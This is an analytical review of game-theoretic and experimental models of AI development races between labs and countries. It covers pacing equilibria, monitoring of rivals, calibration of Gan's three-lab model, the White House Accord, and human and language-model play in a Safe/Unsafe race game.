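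When both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. When both pace themselves by staying level with the safety threshold, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Racing therefore raises the growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β) but brings a loss equal to the hazard. Pacing can be an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least as large as the gain in growth.

Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the safety threshold as attractive as it is under the changing hazard. In their numerical example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, which puts the lower cutoff at 0.5. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, so pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit and racing 0.345.

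Both firms prefer pacing in that case, but racing by both is also an equilibrium. A leader that slows down against a rival that never does gives up its own growth, worth (1 − g)α, and the rival's growth hurts it just the same. In the paper's example, a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing gets 0.340, slightly less than it gets by racing throughout. The upper cutoff is therefore (1 − g)α, which is 1 here. Above it, a short slowdown benefits the leader even if the rival always races, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

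The leader alone determines how far the frontier is above the safety threshold, so danger can lead it to slow down even if its rival never stops. Slowing down makes both firms safer until the rival catches up. The follower in Tan's model can't reduce the danger this way.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm loses only its future profits in a catastrophe, and no separate parameter sets the size of the loss. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Gan's three labs similarly bear only part of the hazard that their speed adds.

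Restraint also depends on where the firms start. If the hazard jumps to a constant 0.9 above the safety threshold and the other numbers stay the same, the formulas imply that two firms that are level with each other will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold. If they are further above it, waiting for safety to catch up takes too long, and they race under the same strategies. This gives some support to Tan's distinction between the start and the end of a race, even in a model where firms can stop at any time.

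#### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays invisible, and earns nothing, until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. This lets a firm build a lead before its rival notices. At low hazard, pacing cannot be sustained, however short the lag. At intermediate hazard, it can be sustained only if the lag does not exceed a limit, and at high hazard it can be sustained with any lag.

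Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts that limit at about 0.61 with a constant hazard of 0.9, but at only 0.09 with a hazard of 0.6. One unit is the time a firm needs at full speed to gain one unit of capability, and it doesn't correspond to months. Restraint therefore requires much more openness when the danger is moderate than when it is high. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities.

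Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), makes stopping irreversible and places the danger in developing AI rather than in having it. A firm continues as long as further progress raises its profits at a faster proportional rate than the hazard. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If firms learn of this slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

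More transparency doesn't always help in that model. When firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can give each one a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which eliminates an equilibrium in which both stop at once. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

### The three structures compared

| | Tan | Abraham and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
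| Timing | One deployment ends the race | One simultaneous choice of pace; also a repeated version | Firms choose their speed continuously |
| Reversibility | None | None in the single choice; countries can change pace in the repeated version | Firms can pause and resume, but keep the capability they have |
| Who bears the loss | Both players, whoever deploys | Both countries, if either accelerates | Both firms lose all future profits; harm to others doesn't count |
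| What players observe | Payoffs and risk; monitoring enters only in the policy discussion | Payoffs, but not the rival's current choice; past choices in the repeated version | The rival's capability, at once or after a lag |
| Policy conclusion | Impose liability and share the prize | Build a common view of the risk and ways to verify restraint | Make internal capabilities visible early |

The loss is shared in all three columns. The conclusions differ because the columns have different entries for timing and observation, which determine whether a player that holds back can expect anything in return.

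### A moratorium and an early warning

Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model is in between, because a pausing state can still win safely. With two equal states and the settings of the earlier example, a pausing state beats a racing one about 18 percent of the time. Pausing therefore cuts the total risk from 15 to about 12 percent, so the loss doesn't cancel completely.

That small difference explains why the harm from a catastrophe had to reach about 8.9 before a state would pause against a racing rival. Halving technological uncertainty (σ) leaves the pausing state with almost no chance of winning and raises this threshold to about 53. As uncertainty approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, and against a racing rival the model behaves like Tan's.

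Unequal rivals can also make different choices. If one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale and the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader does best to pause and the other state does best to race. Two equal states that considered the catastrophe just as bad could both pause. Roussel and colleagues justify the all-or-nothing choice by saying that governments decide in such coarse terms, and they justify modeling only two players by citing the concentration of talent and computing power.

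A warning from a competitor can look like manipulation, which makes expectations hard to change, and none of these models includes this problem. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) addresses it by describing two laboratories, each with private evidence about danger, that decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share what they know. In this model, the laboratories fear losing their place in the race and wait for too high a level of risk before acting, so even compelling warnings fail to bring joint action. Sharing only the most alarming evidence makes rivals trust it less. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

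Warnings can therefore fail for different reasons. Tan's players believe the warning and race anyway, these laboratories may not believe it, and Ding's rivals believe it but may speed up in response.

### Facts that would favour one structure

An analyst can learn little from the fact that developers are racing. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as researchers were warning of extinction. That behavior fits equally well with the suicide region and with a coordination game in which each side expected the other to race.

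What a developer would do if its rivals held back is more telling. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange. It is only weak evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, because company heads can say such things without committing to them and don't speak for governments.

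Whether a rival can respond in time is easier to measure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. An agreement can hold only if each side has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In the example, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That source disappears as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With the leader's computing power, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

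The share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader is therefore worth estimating. If it is large, a pause by the leader slows both sides, and danger can restrain the leader much as it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If the follower relies mostly on its own research, a pause by the leader gives the follower the prize sooner, and Tan's comparison becomes more realistic. Gan's 81 percent is only the value that makes the model reproduce the assumed lag and catch-up time, so someone would still have to measure the real share.

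Analysts can also look at what coming second is worth. If trailing developers keep many of their customers after a rival's breakthrough, the follower's share isn't close to zero. With a share of 40 percent, the preemption threshold in the earlier example rises from 1.25 to 6.25. Analysts could use accident records to check whether harm comes mainly from developing new systems, in which case stopping development ends it, or from systems already in use, which stay dangerous during a pause. Liability law also matters because any loss that falls only on the developer who causes it doesn't cancel out.

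The right structure may change over time. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later the follower broke the agreement, the faster it could catch up. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Both countries will pay for enough monitoring only while the catch-up time is above about 6.9 months, a threshold it falls below after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. An analyst who finds that rivals have time to respond today also needs to know how fast their computing power is growing.

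## Separating a model's findings from its inputs

In Gan's model, three competing labs complete an AI takeoff in 18 months, and a shared rule on how much research each lab does would extend that to 69 months. Only the 69-month figure is a finding, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's worked example and built the model to reproduce it.

Summaries print a model's findings and inputs side by side. To tell them apart, an analyst can ask whether each number could have come out differently while the calibration targets stayed the same. Answering this requires some knowledge of how the model works.

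### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. The lab divides it among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. When the labs race, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent.

In the model, capability runs from 0, the Automated Coder, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the takeoff is the time between them. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the pace of research. Because compute keeps growing, halving the share a lab devotes to research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.

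Safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger at every later level of capability. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts that danger by about 64 percent.

The danger has two sources. State hazard accrues each month that a model of a given capability is in use, while step hazard accrues with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the newly trained model. A lab that slows down is exposed to state hazard for more months, but it knows more about safety when it reaches each capability level. Gan calls the net effect of a month's delay the value of a month. If that value is 1 percent, a further month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

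The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs' stakes, but each lab's research affects only its own third of the hazard.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if its value is at least as high as a hurdle:

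racing lab: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

common rule: r

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For racing labs, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, the labs' neglect of the hazard they impose on each other for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5.

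The common rule sets one research share for all the labs, chosen to maximize their joint payoff. The labs then all arrive together and none gains a lead, so discounting is the only part of the hurdle that remains. Research falls to 0.06 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent.

### Opening the worked example

The worked example comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post that the AI Futures Project wrote in about a week. It proposes ways for the United States to slow its own AI companies. One proposal is a legal cap on risk, with outside assessors estimating how dangerous each company's work is. To show how a government might set the cap, the group gives some numbers "for the sake of example", after saying that it is highly uncertain about them. These include the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover.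 The example also includes three companies and a cap that lowers the risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

All of these numbers are inputs to Gan's model, except for the condition about China.

| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 18 months and 75 percent risk when labs race | The worked example |
| 50 percent of compute on research when labs race | An assumption |
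| Strength of the contest | A fit that makes racing labs choose the 50 percent |
| Speed at which safety research lowers danger | A fit to the example's 40 percent |
| 69 months and 6 percent risk under a common rule | A calculation |

The 40 percent figure means different things in the post and the model. In the post, it is the risk under a system of assessors, which can push companies towards safer designs and closer monitoring as well as a slower pace. Gan applies it to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and acknowledges that linking the figure to a pause is a modelling assumption. The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have had such a pause in mind. It puts the average risk under the cap at roughly 1 percent a month for each company, and three companies at that rate reach 40 percent in about 17 months, not 30.

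The 69-month result depends heavily on this link, because safety learning makes delay worthwhile. Without it, labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If safety research worked twice as fast and the other settings stayed the same, the common rule would allow 1.96 percent of compute for research, and the takeoff would last about 40 months by Gan's formula.

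The result also depends on compute doubling repeatedly for almost six years, growing to about 2,900 times its starting level. By the end, 0.06 percent of a lab's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, but the common rule delays the end of the takeoff by 51 months. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays the end by no more than 12 months, which gives a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent risk. This result is more useful to a government that won't let a foreign rival overtake it.

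### What the contest explains

Gan concludes that most of the pressure to race comes from the contest, but did not measure how much an early arrival is worth to a lab. Labs stop at 50 percent research only if their hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Discounting and the shared hazard account for 0.75 percentage points of that, and Gan set the strength of the contest to supply the rest.

The contest's part is therefore a residual, and it absorbs any motive for speed that the model omits, such as national rivalry or pressure from investors. Changing the assumed risk shows how much this matters:

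| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Value of a month at 50 percent research | Left for the contest | Effect of a one-year lead on a lab's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 7.5% | × 2.5 |
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.4% | × 1.5 |
| 25% | 1.7% | 1.0% | × 1.1 |
| 11.8% | 0.75% | 0 | none |
| 10% | 0.63% | less than 0 | no fit |

The last column follows from Gan's formulas, with the prize still at half of the industry's value. It is supposed to describe a market, but the market is the same in every row. A one-year lead becomes less valuable only because the estimate of AI's danger is lower.

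If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, the fit fails because labs would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for arriving early. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, and argues that the model's figure should be higher than general estimates because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff. This is a reasonable argument about the actual risk, but labs act on the risk they believe in, and the model assumes that every lab shares the analyst's estimate. If the people running the labs think the risk is 10 percent, competition may not explain any of their speed.

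Even at 75 percent, the fit determines only the product of the contest's strength and the size of the prize. The model produces the same race if the prize is a quarter of the industry's value and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by 6, or if the prize is three quarters of that value and the lead multiplies the odds by 1.8.

#### The order of removal

The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on which of the two forces separating racing from the common rule the analyst removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If the analyst first makes each lab count all of the hazard that its own research adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

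The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of its hazard will accept three times as much danger for any given gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Gan therefore also reports the contest's average share over both orders, which is 65 percent. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the contest's share is 69 percent if it goes first and 20 percent if it goes second. The average is then 44 percent, so the shared hazard accounts for more than the contest does.

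Gan reports the shares for both levels of risk and the averages over both orders in the abstract, and admits in the text that the calibration target largely fixes the contest's share of the hurdle. The remaining finding is that if labs believe full speed carries a 75 percent risk and still put half their compute into research, discounting and shared hazard cannot be their only reasons.

### Where the fit fails

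If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, 50 percent research is not an equilibrium at any contest strength. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure. With a 9-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks at 16 percent research and then falls. A lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible.

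Gan notes that the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model range from 9 to 18 months for this stretch. The baseline is at the slow end of that range, and the fit fails at the fast end. The fit also fails if the risk after the 12-month pause is above about 49 percent instead of 40, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total.

The labs can still race even if the fit fails. When Gan keeps the contest at its baseline strength and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, the labs put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

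Gan's appendix varies the inputs one at a time, including the number of labs, the growth of compute and the level of risk. Removing the contest first closes between 69 and 96 percent of the gap in these cases. This range is less reassuring than it looks because in most cases Gan refits the contest so that racing labs still choose 50 percent. Varying the safety share or the formula for safety learning could not have changed any of the numbers, as Gan points out, because the labs never move away from the safety share at which the model is refitted.

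The checks without refitting are more informative. They show that the danger of racing in the model depends strongly on the strength of the contest, which nobody has measured. When the contest is half as strong, racing labs spend 8 percent of their compute on research, take 29 months and face a 49 percent risk. When it is twice as strong, they spend 95 percent, take less than 15 months and face an 81 percent risk.

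### Does the White House Accord slow the race?

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

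Gan concludes that the accord does not slow the race in the model. The accord leaves the number of labs, the discount rate, the prize and the contest unchanged, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.3 percent and the labs still choose 50 percent research.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that audits don't change a lab's research share or its reward for speed. Running the model can't test that assumption, because it is built into how the model represents the accord. The assumption would be wrong if an auditor's objections delayed a training run, or if an audit convinced a lab that its work was more dangerous than it had thought. It might also be wrong if the companies learned from their regular meetings how fast their rivals were moving. Fudenberg and Koh found that seeing rivals' progress can sustain restraint, but each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole takeoff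 and can't respond to anything it learns. Gan says the model doesn't measure how well the monitoring and oversight work.

The accord could still lower the risk by increasing safety research. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be about 4 percent.

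But 25 and 75 add up to 100, so these labs have stopped serving customers. This doesn't lower their payoff, because the payoff leaves out customer revenue. A real lab that pays for its chips out of revenue couldn't speed up that much, so the extra safety research would probably reduce the risk further than Gan calculates. Gan lists the missing revenue among the model's limits.

### Does open source slow it?

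In the ideal form of open source that Gan considers, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all the labs work from the same frontier. More research by one lab brings forward every lab's arrival equally, so it can't produce a lead. It also raises the hazard that all the labs share, in the same proportion as it saves time. Each lab therefore makes the same tradeoff between danger and delay that a common rule would set, and average research falls to 0.06 percent, the level under that rule.

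This requires labs to publish everything immediately. Gan names three ways real releases fall short. Labs publish late and keep some research private, either of which lets them gain from speed again. Foreign rivals can also read what labs publish, which the model leaves out.

The model also makes two assumptions that are easier to miss. It assumes that all the labs have equal compute, so none can use the shared findings to build a stronger AI than the others by running more chips. It also assumes that the only hazard is the labs' own misaligned systems, so outsiders can't use the published findings to cause a catastrophe. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists using AI would have no reason to accept the result.

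The race model by Armstrong and colleagues leads to the opposite result for equally capable developers. When two teams know they are equally capable, they take no precautions, because the smallest cut in safety wins the race. Gan's open-source labs are also equally capable, but they almost stop. The models differ in whether a developer can still get ahead by taking a risk. A lab that publishes its findings but can skip safety tests to release a product sooner falls between the two models.

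### Do more labs mean more risk?

Gan finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. The share of compute that labs put into research rises from 11 percent with two labs to 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four. The risk rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

As the abstract states, this result about incentives holds the industry's total hazard fixed for any given research share. Four labs are then no more dangerous than three that do the same share of research, and each lab carries a quarter of the hazard instead of a third. A lab with a smaller part of the hazard has less reason to slow down. Gan chose this convention to isolate the effect on incentives, and also works out the case in which every new lab adds its own hazard. The formulas give these hurdles, in percent a month:

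| Number of labs | Total hazard fixed | Hazard per lab fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

In the right-hand column, five labs have the same hurdle as two, so each lab does the same share of research in both cases. Risk still rises, because five labs at that share produce two and a half times the cumulative hazard of two. More labs mean more risk under both conventions, but in this column the cause is mainly the number of places where something can go wrong, while under the other convention it is stronger incentives to race.

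In both columns, each new lab brings its own full stock of compute, so a fourth lab increases the industry's total by a third. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead hold the industry's resources fixed and divide them among more firms. They find that this division shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises total speed and the risk once AGI arrives.

The agreement between the two models is some evidence for their shared conclusion, because they make opposite assumptions about resources. A government still needs to know which kind of entry it faces. Entry by researchers who leave a lab and rent chips it would otherwise have used is closer to the fixed pool, while entry by a company that builds new data centres is closer to Gan's case. The distinction matters because, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm can make AI safer when there are few firms.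 The University of Chicago Harris School (2026) quotes Dziuda, one of the model's creators, as favouring both fewer competitors and more support for those that remain.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, wrote equations for any number of developers but solved them only for two, with no entry or exit, so their results are not evidence about the effect of adding labs. Their equations do show why it matters whether every lab can cause a disaster or only the winner can. Suppose each lab independently has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster. If every lab can cause one, the chance of a safe outcome is 81 percent with two labs and 66 percent with four. If only the winner can cause one, the chance stays at 90 percent however many labs compete.

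Jensen and colleagues also assume that labs must buy their compute, which Gan does not. A new lab that buys many chips may raise the price for everyone. They find that, with two identical labs, a higher price makes the outcome safer only if doubling spending on both performance and safety would make AI less safe. Otherwise, a higher price makes the outcome more dangerous.

Moving towards a single dominant lab doesn't steadily reduce the risk either. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one lab makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rival can no longer compete, but a smaller subsidy can make the outcome less safe. They checked these claims by solving the model at many parameter settings, which they say is not a proof.

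The number of labs also affects whether rivals follow one lab's restraint. The University of Chicago Harris School reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, a lab that cuts its research to 0.06 percent brings its two rivals down only from 50 to 35 percent. This achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

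How rivals respond to a smaller slowdown depends on the ratio of the prize to what a lab keeps if it loses. Rivals slow down if that ratio is above N(N − 2), which is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. Below the threshold, they speed up if they have compute to spare. Gan assumed a ratio of exactly 3, which is the threshold for the three labs, so a small change in the prize would decide whether the first step towards restraint slows the rivals or speeds them up.

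## Comparing assumed behaviour with experiments

Every race model needs a rule for how developers choose. In the models discussed so far, each player works out its best reply to the others. In evolutionary game models, players instead follow simple strategies and copy those who earn more. Researchers can compare both rules with what people do when they play a race game for money.

### A race among imitators

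In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues built an evolutionary model of an AI race. In the abstract of the 2020 journal version, they warn that believing a race exists can create one.

Two teams need a fixed number of rounds to reach a large prize. A safe team takes precautions in every round, which reduces its payoff. An unsafe team skips them and works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. A team can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, which means it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

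A population of 100 teams races in pairs, over and over. Now and then a team compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy, with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more the other team earns and β is how strongly earnings matter. With β at 0.1, a team copies one that earns 10 more with probability 73 percent, and one that earns 10 less with probability 27 percent.

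When the prize is close, the results depend on two thresholds for p. Above 1 − 1/s, teams earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe. Imitation favours safety only above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, teams cut corners and earn more by doing so, so enforcing safety would do harm. Between 33 and 78 percent, teams cut corners even though they would all earn more if nobody did, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, teams tend towards safety without regulation.

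The 3 in the second formula is the ratio of an unsafe team's total prizes to a safe team's, counting one race against each type of team. A safe team gets half a prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. Before adjusting for speed and risk, an unsafe team gets a whole prize against a safe team and half a prize against another unsafe one, for a total of 1.5.

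Players who calculate exactly would be harder to predict than players who imitate. With the same numbers, it is an equilibrium for every team to cut corners at practically any risk, and once p exceeds 67 percent it is also an equilibrium for every team to be safe. Above 67 percent, exact calculation therefore doesn't settle which outcome occurs, whereas imitation leads to one of the two. The 78 percent boundary thus depends on the assumption that teams copy success.

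### What places the boundaries

Other assumptions move the boundaries too. The first two rows below are Han and colleagues' results, and the others follow from changing one assumption in their formulas, with s at 1.5:

| Assumption | Mutual safety is better above | Imitation favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, two teams | 33% | 78% |
| Five teams | 33% | 94% |
| The slower team keeps a fifth of the prize | 33% | 59% |
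| A setback costs outsiders as much as it costs the team | 17% | 78% |
| The prize counts once, however fast it comes | 0% | 67% |

The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races, and that AI development need not be one. The third row shows how much the winner-takes-all assumption can matter.

The fourth row is about how welfare is defined. Han and colleagues measure it by the teams' average earnings, which leaves out harm to anyone else. A government that reads "regulation lowers social welfare" may not realise that "social" refers only to the teams.

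The last row is easier to miss. The model measures a team's success by its average payoff per round, and a fast race has fewer rounds, so the same prize counts for 1.5 times as much as in a slower one. That makes sense if the winners go straight into another race. If the prize comes only once, speed adds nothing to its value, and the region where regulation does harm disappears.

Han and colleagues also report that the boundaries don't move if a setback hurts both teams. This is because a setback takes away only earnings, and a safe team that loses the race to an unsafe one has almost none left to lose. Modelling a catastrophe that left both teams worse off than before the race would require a separate term in the payoffs.

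The model includes a simple form of regulation, a chance that someone detects unsafe work. But a team caught doing unsafe work loses only that round's income and can still win the prize, so detection affects neither boundary when the prize is close. The model can therefore identify where regulation is needed, but it can't test whether inspections would work there.

If the prize is far away, income from each round matters more, and Han and colleagues' advice can reverse. Without detection, conditionally safe teams tend to displace unsafe ones once p exceeds the cost of safety divided by the market's value per round. But teams earn more from mutual safety only when p is above twice that ratio. The ratio is a quarter in their example, so when p is between 25 and 50 percent, teams can end up too safe to maximise their earnings and, in the model, encouraging risk would be better. If safety cost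 half as much, that range would be 12.5 to 25 percent.

### Do people copy success?

The evidence for imitation is mixed. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours each. Eighty could see their neighbours' earnings and 64 could not. Cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 percent in both groups. But players who could see earnings imitated neighbours who had earned more than they had, and did so more when the difference was larger. Several earlier experiments that Grujić and Lenaerts review found little or no imitation.

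The teams in Han and colleagues' model learn from many completed races. Even if people do imitate, a race to superintelligence may happen only once, with a few developers and no past winners to copy.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han turned the race into an online game for paid participants. They recruited 471 people, 340 of whom finished, and their main analysis covers 338.

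The two players in a pair chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time in each round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player's payoffs for the round were:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least 5 rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it stopped with probability 0.2, which gives an average of 9 rounds. The player who finished ahead won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. Winners and tied players then risked losing all their earnings from the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who finished behind faced no such risk.

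Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. Yet from the second round on, people in these three groups chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

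An evolutionary model with strong imitation fits the experimental results poorly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model predicts about 99, 98 and 2 percent Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by setting the imitation strength, β, to 0.01 and letting players switch strategies at random 5 percent of the time. The model fits people's choices only when earnings have little effect on them. With β at 0.01, a player copies someone who earns 50 units more, half the value of the prize, with probability 62 percent, compared with 50 percent if earnings had no effect.

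#### Reacting to a rival

People's choices depended more on the course of the race. In a regression that treats each influence separately, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often. In the most detailed regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent.

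The evidence about lagging is much weaker than the evidence about the rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in exploratory analysis, after their original predictions had failed, but the effect of lagging is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). It loses significance if the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients suggest the opposite pattern, that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. The simpler regression shows no clear effect of position.

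The researchers also did not assign players to fall behind. In this game, a player can be behind only if the rival has chosen Unsafe more often, so some of the apparent effect of being behind may be a reaction to the rival's earlier moves.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 players' records from each model with the records of 340 people, and measured which facts about the race best predicted each group's Unsafe choices:

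| Players | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Best predictor of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's last move for one |

People also varied more than any one language model did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among people, while every Claude Opus 5 record and 93 percent of the Claude Sonnet 5 records fell into two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People ranged from nearly always safe to nearly always unsafe at every risk level.

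GPT-5.4-nano came within 2 percentage points of the human average but imitated people poorly. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. A simulation that used the model because its average matched would give misleading results about any policy that works through rivals' reactions.

The wording of the prompt can affect a model's choices more than the game does. Telling a model that it was playing a risk-seeking executive, rather than a very cautious one, raised its rate of choosing Unsafe by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, which the experimenters measured with a choice of gambles, had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe.

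A language model can also return valid moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Qwen is not one of the seven models in the comparison, so its score is weak evidence about theirs. But the result does show that quizzing a model on the rules is not enough to check whether it can keep track of the game.

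Han and colleagues' theory predicts more corner-cutting in larger groups. Pham and colleagues tested races with three, four and five players, and found Unsafe rates of 16, 27 and 22 percent for GPT-5-nano and 84, 87 and 84 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. This is a weak test of the theory, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with group size.

### Which assumptions the results bear on

Many race models give every developer the same preferences, but people's preferences vary. If each of five developers independently has a 20 percent chance of being the type that races whatever the others do, the chance that at least one of them races is 67 percent. A model with five identical, average developers leaves out this possibility, although a single reckless developer may be enough to make the others speed up.

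The experiments also count against models such as Gan's, which, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium models of pacing, don't let developers react during the race. Han and colleagues' conditionally safe teams react to a rival's last move but not to the size of the gap. People's reaction to the last move is better supported than their reaction to the gap, so an analyst should add it first. Adding this reaction could make both recklessness and restraint spread further than a model with fixed choices allows.

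When language models play AI companies in a simulation, the choice of model can determine the result. Under identical rules, the simulated companies would mostly hold back with GPT-5-nano and mostly race with a Gemini Flash model. Before anyone uses such a simulation, its builders should show that the conclusion holds across different models and wordings, and that the models can keep track of the game.

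### What the experiments cannot test

The stakes were small, with the 100-unit prize worth £2 and bonuses capped at £5. The participants were 28 years old on average and decided alone, whereas the head of an AI laboratory answers to investors, a board and perhaps a government. People might be more careful with a company than with £2, or they might be less willing to lose the race.

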